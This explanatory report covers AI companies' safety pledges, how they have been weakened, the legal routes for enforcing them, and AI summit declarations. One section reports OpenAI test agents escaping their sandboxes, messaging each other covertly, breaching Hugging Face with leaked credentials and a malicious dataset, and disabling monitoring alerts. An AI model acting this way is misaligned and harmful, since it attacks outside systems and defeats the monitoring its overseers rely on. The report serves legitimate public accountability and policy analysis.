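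The letter could not have prompted the late report, which had already been out for months. If pressure helped, it was probably the press coverage in the spring. The letter was mainly about the next model, where the result looks better. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework that same month. But it might well have published on time without the letter. Google had not accepted the parliamentarians' definition of deployment, and California and the European Union had by then adopted rules on this kind of reporting.

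### Google's weapons pledge

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons resulted from a successful campaign. In 2018, thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. These listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violated international norms and weapons.

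Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

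Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. The Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting its employees or the public. Google did not restore the list.

Employees may have less power than in 2018, but they were also asking for something that would cost Google more. Maven was a small contract, and Google could drop it without leaving the defence market for good. By 2025, military and intelligence agencies were important customers for AI and cloud computing, and Google's competitors were eager to serve them.

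The change also left critics with less to quote. An employee who learned of a weapons project could no longer point to a company rule against it, and could only argue that Google should bring the rule back. International law is a much weaker substitute because it permits many weapons.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing training if its models improved faster than it could put those safeguards in place. The first version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor racing towards catastrophe. Later versions added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.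 Even with these exceptions, the promise to pause greatly helped Anthropic's reputation as the careful developer, and other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards. Anthropic also set out what it thought the whole industry should do. It would still consider delaying development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

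The largest organised protest came on 18 November 2026, as Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter.

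Anthropic was still making the argument Kaplan had made in February. Rugaber and colleagues noted that Dario Amodei had meanwhile become one of the most prominent people calling for a slowdown. A company can, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. The statement did not stop the share offering.

The range of signatories made the statement newsworthy, but may also have limited what it could achieve. The Next Web described the signatories as including both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The two groups could agree that Anthropic's words and actions didn't match, but probably not on which of them Anthropic should change.

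### When does an appeal get a result?

Four famous disputes are too few to support a general rule, and people may hear less about cases where a company quietly corrected a mistake. Still, how much a company had to give up to comply explains a good deal of the difference between them. A safety report takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment, and Google published one within weeks. Giving a research team a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would have taken chips away from products. Refusing weapons work or pausing a leading model could cost billions of dollars.

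The wording of the pledges also affected how easily outsiders could check them. Google could not pretend that it had published a model card when it had not. OpenAI's promise sounded just as easy to check because it included a number, but the company controlled both the accounts and the definition of safety work. OpenAI responded to the senators' letter with a new interpretation of the promise because that was the easiest answer to give. The senators might have done better to ask how much computing power 20% had meant in July 2023 and how much the team had received.

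Campaigners also need to appeal to a pledge while the company still claims to honor it. Google insisted in 2025 that it was keeping its Seoul commitments, so the parliamentarians could dispute what those commitments required. Once a company has openly withdrawn a pledge, the charge of hypocrisy is much weaker. Critics must then argue about whether the old policy was right, the argument that accountability politics is supposed to avoid.

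The official power of those making an appeal seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Neither the 60 parliamentarians nor the five senators got what they asked for, although both groups sat in legislatures. The Google employees of 2018 had no official power, but Google needed them to do the work.

### May a company change its mind?

Companies have a reasonable case for revising their promises. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly which tests would reveal a dangerous model or which safeguards would work. A company that had to follow its first pledge forever would be stuck with bad tests, and its lawyers would make the next pledge vaguer. The governments behind the Seoul commitments accepted this when they agreed to the clause on evolving approaches.

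That clause may allow more than its drafters intended. It covers the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model is in paragraph IV. Read literally, the clause lets a company give up even that promise as long as it publishes its reasons. Anthropic published its reasons. A critic could reply that the clause lets a company change how it manages severe risks but not stop managing them, and this seems closer to the document's purpose. No court or regulator is responsible for deciding which reading is right.

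It is harder to say whether competition counts as a change of circumstances. A promise to pause is worth making only because a developer will be tempted not to pause, mostly by competition. If all its competitors had paused too, Anthropic would have given up very little by pausing. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that some of them might not pause.

Anthropic has a serious argument in its defence. It had hoped that its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar limits, and by 2026 the US government had not done so. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the public may be less safe, which would defeat the purpose of the promise. But every leading developer can say the same about its rivals, and OpenAI's lawyers used much the same reasoning to defend its restructuring. If this argument always justifies breaking a promise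 to hold back, such promises cannot restrain developers in a competitive industry.

The claim that no developer can stop alone without losing too much ground also looks weaker than it did in February. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Altman said that pacing OpenAI's progress "includes sometimes not training a model", Rugaber and colleagues reported. The halt shows that a developer can hold back for a while without its rivals' agreement, although a short delay sets a developer back much less than an indefinite pause would, and OpenAI had just been through an embarrassing security incident.

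In 2018 Google listed weapons among the things it would not do, and it did not present that list as a forecast about geopolitics. Hassabis and Manyika later gave reasons for working with democratic governments, but if building weapons was wrong for the reasons Google's employees gave, stronger competition from China would not make it right. Saying that it now thought the original judgment was mistaken would have been more candid of Google, and easier to argue with.

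Other people's reliance on a promise should also count. Employees choose where to work partly because of such promises, and The Midas Project warned that companies profit from the reputation these promises bring. Legislators may also hold back from passing laws because of them. Duball described the 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress could not agree on. A company that offers a pledge in place of a law has less excuse for withdrawing it before a law is passed.

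By these standards Anthropic revised its promise more honourably than OpenAI did. Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and replaced the old commitment with something checkable, whereas OpenAI maintained that its promise had always meant something else. But Anthropic had received credit for its promise for more than two years, and the first version made an exception only for an extreme emergency. In 2023, when employees, customers and governments were deciding how far to trust it, Anthropic could have said that the promise also depended on what ordinary competitors did.

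## When does breaking a public pledge become unlawful?

Breaking a voluntary pledge is not usually unlawful in itself. Google announced that it was dropping its promise not to build AI for weapons, and Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, so from then on nobody could accuse either company of hiding its policy. A company is in more legal danger if it misleads people about what it is doing, or if a legislature has made its safety policy enforceable. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that its public assurances about safety were misleading.

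### Facts, promises and vague praise

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in 1983. A company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, which means it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

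Suppose a developer writes on its website, "We monitor our models throughout testing." This is a claim about present facts, which an investigator can check against the company's records. If staff had switched off monitoring for the most dangerous tests, the claim would be misleading even if they had monitored all the others.

Now suppose the developer had written, "Next year we will monitor every test", and then didn't. The statement was not false when published, but it was deceptive if the company never intended to keep its promise. California's Civil Code lists a promise made "without any intention of performing it" as a form of deceit. Proof of the company's intent normally has to come from internal documents, since people also break promises they meant to keep.

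"Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is what lawyers call puffery, praise so vague that no evidence could show it to be false. Courts assume that reasonable people discount it, and they have sometimes treated ethics codes in much the same way. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a securities lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard. The company's chief executive had promoted its ethics code and then violated it, but the court reasoned that such codes are aspirational. Securities cases have their own rules, but a developer could make a similar argument about its published principles.

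OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to superalignment was precise, but it was about the future, so an investigator would need evidence that OpenAI had no real plan in July 2023 to provide that power. If OpenAI said today that it had provided the power, its records could prove that claim false. Campaigners can therefore make an old promise more useful by asking the company to state publicly what it has done to keep it.

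Materiality is a problem for many safety pledges. Someone choosing a chatbot probably cares whether it gives dangerous medical advice, but may never have thought about how the company tests models it hasn't released. The FTC, however, presumes that express claims are material, because companies seldom make claims they expect customers to ignore. The company can still try to show that customers did not care.

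The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company faces a fine if it breaks that order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. Members of the public cannot sue under section 5, but they can complain to the FTC. The privacy campaign group EPIC did so in *In re OpenAI* (2024), asking the FTC to act against OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC also has limited authority over nonprofits, so it could act more easily against OpenAI's PBC than against the OpenAI Foundation.

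### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, which is close to the FTC's standard for deception. "Unfair" is vaguer, and California's courts have used several tests for it.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which allows a plaintiff to sue over a breach of almost any other law, even one that has no penalties of its own. For example, Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train their models, but it has no enforcement clause. LawAI, a research group, expects the attorney general to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, if he enforces it at all.

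The attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $2,500 for each violation. That is trivial for a large company unless there are many violations, so the size of the penalty depends largely on how the judge counts them. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, where the trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

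### *Kasky v. Nike*

A company accused of misleading the public may reply that it was taking part in a political debate. The US Constitution strongly protects political speech. It gives less protection to commercial speech, such as advertising, and none to commercial speech that is misleading. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court had to decide whether a company defending its own conduct is engaging in political or commercial speech.

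During the 1990s, critics accused Nike of relying on sweatshops in Asia. Nike responded with press releases and with letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers who made its products received the wages and overtime required by local law. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the statements were false.

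Nike lost by four votes to three. The majority considered the speaker, the audience and the content of the statements. Nike sold shoes, it was trying to reassure people who might buy them, and it was describing its own operations, which it could check more easily than anyone else. The dissenters objected that Nike risked a lawsuit over any mistake in its reply, while its critics could make mistakes fairly safely. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, so no court ruled whether its statements were false.

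A web page about how OpenAI secures its tests looks a lot like Nike's letters, because OpenAI sells a product, its customers read the site, and the page describes its own operations. Sam Altman's Senate testimony is different because he was speaking to legislators, and the Constitution also protects people who petition the government. A judge might treat the same sentence as commercial speech on OpenAI's website and as political speech in the Senate. Altman's opinions about how AI will change the world would have strong protection almost anywhere.

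xAI's challenge to Assembly Bill 2013 also concerns the limits of commercial speech. A district judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). A broad victory for xAI could make it harder for states to require developers to publish safety information.

Kasky sued Nike on behalf of the public, without claiming that he had lost any money himself. California law let anyone do this until voters changed it in 2004. Private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property, and if they are suing over a false statement, they generally also have to show that they relied on it. An attorney general can sue without showing loss or reliance.

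### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In spring 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, working through tasks on their own. They were supposed to stay in sandboxes, test environments with no access to the internet or to one another. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI ran these tests without the filters it uses in its products to stop risky cyber activity. Removing the filters is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the sandbox then has to keep the model contained.

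It didn't hold, because the agents could use an internal copy of the software tool Artifactory. By 12 May they were using it to leave messages for one another, and by 26 May they had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance, according to Not For Private Gain. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents soon built another message board.

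On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials to request private data from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that caused its servers to reveal confidential information, including more credentials. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters of servers. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days. OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until days later, when it heard from Hugging Face.

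### What California accuses OpenAI of

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In his lawsuit, he accuses both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC of misleading the public, in violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance.

The California Department of Justice says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. The state argues that these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted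 summary of the complaint, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of not providing the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If the summary is accurate, the state is using a voluntary safety policy as evidence of deception.

The state's strongest case probably rests on OpenAI's statements about monitoring. The word "robust" may be puffery on its own, but whether OpenAI monitored a test is a question of fact. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It could reply that it was describing its general approach and never promised to run every monitor on every test. An assurance from early 2026 may have been honest, but OpenAI would find it harder to defend repeating it after its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June.

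Bonta also has to show that the assurances mattered to the people who read them. ChatGPT subscribers are not paying to use OpenAI's research sandbox. But *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents also got administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. A business that trusts OpenAI with confidential data would surely want to know about that access.

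OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total does not show how serious each case was or how many tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI and others identified some of the incidents only after the Hugging Face attack, so for the deception claim, the state will need to show how many OpenAI knew about when it gave its assurances.

The complaint also includes OpenAI's own later disclosures. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state also accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of the problem, so withholding information carries a risk as well, even though a company's lawyers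 might see the complaint as a reason to publish less.

### The nuisance claim and the penalties

The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The classic examples are blocked roads and foul air, but courts have applied the doctrine more broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay to remove the hazard, even though most of the paint was decades old.

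Bonta says that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. But a nuisance is normally a condition that a court can remove. OpenAI can say that it has fixed the sandbox, and the state will then have to show that the danger continues. The many other incidents help the state show this.

A private citizen would struggle to make the same claim. An AI safety advocate in Hawaii asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures, arguing in part that the products were a public nuisance. The judge dismissed the case for lack of standing but let him amend most of it, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

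California wants an injunction, the profits from the allegedly unlawful practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The maximum penalty for each defendant would be $200,000 if a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $2.5 billion if the judge counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californian customers. Judges can impose less than the maximum, and the defendants would appeal a penalty that large. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money.

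The title page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and press reports describe the same two claims. The opening pages mention neither the restructuring agreements nor SB 53, California's safety law for advanced AI developers. Bonta could use a breach of SB 53 to support the "unlawful" part of an unfair competition claim. The restructuring agreements would be harder to use because he would have to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking, whereas a judge can decide whether a public statement was misleading without knowing anyone's motives.

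OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. Not For Private Gain noted that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems, though it considered OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. But a problem that every lab knows about is foreseeable, as Bonta says this one was. Competitors' failures also don't affect whether OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring were misleading.

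### Other lawsuits and investigations

On 29 September 2026, before Bonta sued, the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had subpoenaed LASST and other nonprofits a year earlier. LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law but did not need to prove that OpenAI had deceived anyone. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST argued that OpenAI had broken California's computer crime law, and that it was unfair to make everyone else bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. A state law in force since January 2026 prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted on its own.

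LASST still has to show that it lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. This may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue under the Unfair Competition Law because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit doesn't count, and a judge will probably look closely at the hours because LASST is a group of lawyers. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". LASST wants an injunction and legal fees but no damages.

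If LASST succeeds, campaigners will be able to sue developers, which charity law rarely allows them to do. This would be most useful when a developer breaks another law. To sue over a misleading pledge, a group would probably also have to show that it had relied on the pledge, which is hard for critics who never believed it.

Other states have focused on ChatGPT's effects on its users. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's deceptive practices law. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarizes the claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also wants to hold Altman personally liable. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to children or dangerous advice to adults. Materiality should be much easier to prove in these cases than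 in Bonta's, because a parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares whether it is safe.

A coalition of state attorneys general has also asked OpenAI for information on many topics, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June. OpenAI said it took their concerns seriously and was cooperating. By the end of September, the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny. If the FTC finds deception, it could seek an order making some of a company's safety promises legally binding, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises.

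### Laws that enforce a company's own safety framework

Deception law allows a company to be careless if it is honest about it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Hirst and Hossain call it the first US law to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. They also report that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws.

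SB 53 requires the developer to explain in its framework how it identifies catastrophic risks, decides which safeguards to apply, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The framework also has to cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally. The developer chooses most of the thresholds and safeguards itself, but if it fails to follow its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

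SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is complying with its framework. Nobody has to prove that a customer relied on the statement. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code agree to write and follow a safety framework, and those that don't must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

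| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties cover | Developers of very large models with revenue over $500 million | Similar developers, also with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models that pose systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforced by | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
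| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is much larger than California's for a big company. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, while a single violation in California could cost it $1 million. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will interpret their frameworks.

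SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also fairly narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, an incident may still count when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack met that standard, which may be one reason Bonta chose older and broader laws.

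### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against a highly capable model acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

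OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. In September, Not For Private Gain still said only that "some have claimed" there was a violation.

SB 53 had already settled that a safety framework should bind OpenAI, so the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what the framework meant. OpenAI wrote the text and would benefit if a court resolved every ambiguity according to what the company says it intended. A judge could instead read the words as an ordinary reader would. This seems the better approach, because the framework exists partly to tell the public what to expect. It would also give companies a reason to write clearly.

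### Do companies promise less when the law can hold them to it?

A cautious lawyer would respond to all this by advising the company to promise less. Nike did something similar after losing in the California Supreme Court, when it decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. Critics of the ruling said it had made companies afraid to talk about their factories. The lawsuit may have delayed Nike's openness, but the company resumed reporting after the settlement and in 2005 disclosed the names and addresses of hundreds of factories that made its products.

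OpenAI provides a more direct test. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, written specifically to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Its older Preparedness Framework stayed in effect. Not For Private Gain called the new document "watered-down" and identified four differences:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent commitment |
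| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent responsibility |
| Models that OpenAI uses internally | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The coalition warned that OpenAI could face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the narrower document, and doubted its commitment to the promises it had left out. This is fairly good evidence for the objection, because OpenAI kept its most demanding promises in one document and wrote a weaker one for regulators. Anthropic also has an SB 53 compliance framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can reasonably separate its legal duties from its ambitions, but campaigners should check which document a promise is in before they rely on it.

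Yet OpenAI did not withdraw its stronger promises, and they seem to have had some effect. In August it paused some training and testing when a new model, Astra, came close to a critical level of cyber capability. But avoiding legal liability had not led OpenAI to write a complete policy. It had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, and the framework left the safeguards for critical models to a future version. OpenAI later rated Astra critical before writing that version.

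A company can still be liable for breaking a promise it made in a voluntary document. If OpenAI tells the public that it follows the Preparedness Framework and it doesn't, that may be deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the official framework. To remove the legal risk, OpenAI would have to tell its customers that it might not follow its own safety policy, which would be bad for business.

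Supporters of these laws also reply that a statute sets a minimum. Before SB 53, a developer could respond to legal risk by publishing nothing. A large developer in California now has to publish a framework, cover the required subjects and follow what it has written. Even if it promises as little as it can, an attorney general can enforce those promises. Developers had also been cutting back their voluntary promises for reasons that had little to do with liability, such as competition and military contracts.

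SB 53 still sets a low minimum, because it mostly lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover and lets the developer set the standards. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The European code demands more on some points, and normally requires independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models. A legislature worried that developers will weaken their pledges could write such requirements into law.

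OpenAI may even have fallen short of California's minimum requirements. SB 53 requires a framework to address risks from internal use, including models that get around the company's oversight, and OpenAI had never allowed the agents that attacked Hugging Face to leave its research environment. If the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't adequately cover such models, Bonta could challenge the document itself.

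## Do campaigners have firmer legal ground against companies than against states?

California can sue a large AI developer that ignores its own safety framework, but nobody can sue a government for ignoring an AI summit declaration. Companies are not always easier to bind than states, though. In climate litigation, Dutch courts ordered the government to meet a precise emissions target, but on appeal refused to set one for the oil company Shell.

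### What the summits ask of states

At the first AI safety summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). In it, they recognise that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolve to cooperate, support a network of safety research and develop policies suited to their own circumstances, but the only date in the text is for the next meeting. They also "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities.

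Ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) the following May. The leaders aim to strengthen cooperation and say they will "strive" to promote shared research. They only "note" the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit, so no government promised to check whether the companies kept them. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement.

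Diplomats choose words like "resolve" and "encourage" partly to avoid creating legal duties, and international law treats a text as a treaty only if the states meant it to bind them. Campaign groups could not bring a case to the International Court of Justice anyway, because it hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A breach would also be hard to identify. If the UK closed its AI Security Institute, critics could say it had abandoned the spirit of the Bletchley Declaration, but they would struggle to find a sentence in it requiring the institute to stay open.

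Making the text binding solves only part of this problem. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, but it has no court of its own and relies on governments to report to a conference of the countries that have joined. Someone who thinks a government has broken the treaty would usually need a domestic law to sue under.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

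In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

The organisers suggest possible red lines, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or developing systems that people cannot shut down, but they leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. They imagine a treaty that each country would write into its own law, with licences for advanced systems and penalties for violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance.

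The Global Call is only partly accountability politics. Its organisers can quote governments on a few points. For example, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But on most of the proposed red lines, governments have not yet made a promise that campaigners could hold them to.

The organisers' timetable was more modest than their headline demand. By the end of 2026 they hoped only to begin work on a treaty, through either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by a group of ministers launching them. The campaign held six workshops in its first six months and spoke to diplomats from more than 20 countries, but by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines with a way to enforce them.

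### Declarations and company promises compared

The table compares the summit declarations with four kinds of text that campaigners have used against developers:

| Text | Duty | Enforcer | Remedy | Ease of withdrawal | Territorial reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Cooperate, talk and support research | None | None | Easy: a government can stop taking part | Every country that joined, including China for Bletchley |
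| Charity's certificate of incorporation | Use the charity's assets for its stated purpose | Attorneys general, and sometimes directors | Blocking a deal, removing directors or recovering assets | Directors can change the wording, but existing assets may stay tied to the old purpose | One organisation |
| Settlement with an attorney general, such as OpenAI's of October 2025 | Specific terms, such as putting the mission first on safety | The attorney general who signed | A court order, though OpenAI's agreement with California lists no penalties | Hard: California's agreement needs both sides' written consent to end it | One organisation and the business it controls |
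| Statutory safety framework under SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The developer can rewrite the framework, but only lawmakers can remove the duty to have one | Large developers subject to California law |
| Bare company pledge | None, except not to mislead people | Nobody for the pledge itself; consumer authorities for deception | Orders and sometimes penalties for deception | Easy: the company can announce a new policy | Wherever local consumer law applies |

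A company pledge on its own is legally almost as weak as a summit declaration, but consumer law forbids companies from misleading their customers about what they are doing. No similar law stops a minister from exaggerating how well a government is keeping its summit promises. The declarations' one advantage is that they come much closer than any of the other texts to covering every major developer.

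### How a Dutch court bound the state

A declaration that no court can enforce may still help a court decide what a binding law requires. The Dutch foundation Urgenda asked the courts to order the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. A district court granted the order in 2015, and an appeal court upheld it in 2018. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected the government's final appeal in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019).

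The government accepted that climate change was dangerous and that it had to reduce emissions, but denied that the law required a particular reduction. The 25% figure came from a 2007 report by the UN's climate science panel, which estimated that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to have a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Governments endorsed that range at successive climate conferences but never made it legally binding.

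The court started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the Netherlands. Articles 2 and 8, which protect life and private and family life, require a state to take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk it knows about. The court held that each country must do "its part" because every country contributes to climate change. It used the non-binding target as evidence of the least that governments and scientists agreed a developed country should do. The Dutch government had itself aimed for a 30% cut until 2011 and never adequately explained why a smaller one would be safe. The judges ordered only the smallest cut in the range and let the government decide how to achieve it.

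They also warned that courts should rely on non-binding agreements in this way only in "clear-cut cases". The International IDEA summary *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* describes the case as the first to apply the Convention to climate obligations. Dutch emissions in 2020 were roughly 25% below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

Other European courts have since ruled against states. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case against Switzerland, that states must adopt and apply measures to limit climate change. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court invalidated production approvals for three oilfields on narrower grounds, in a case about environmental impact assessments. Green (2026) thought the Norwegian court's reasoning brought both advances and setbacks for climate accountability, in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward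 and Two Steps Back*.

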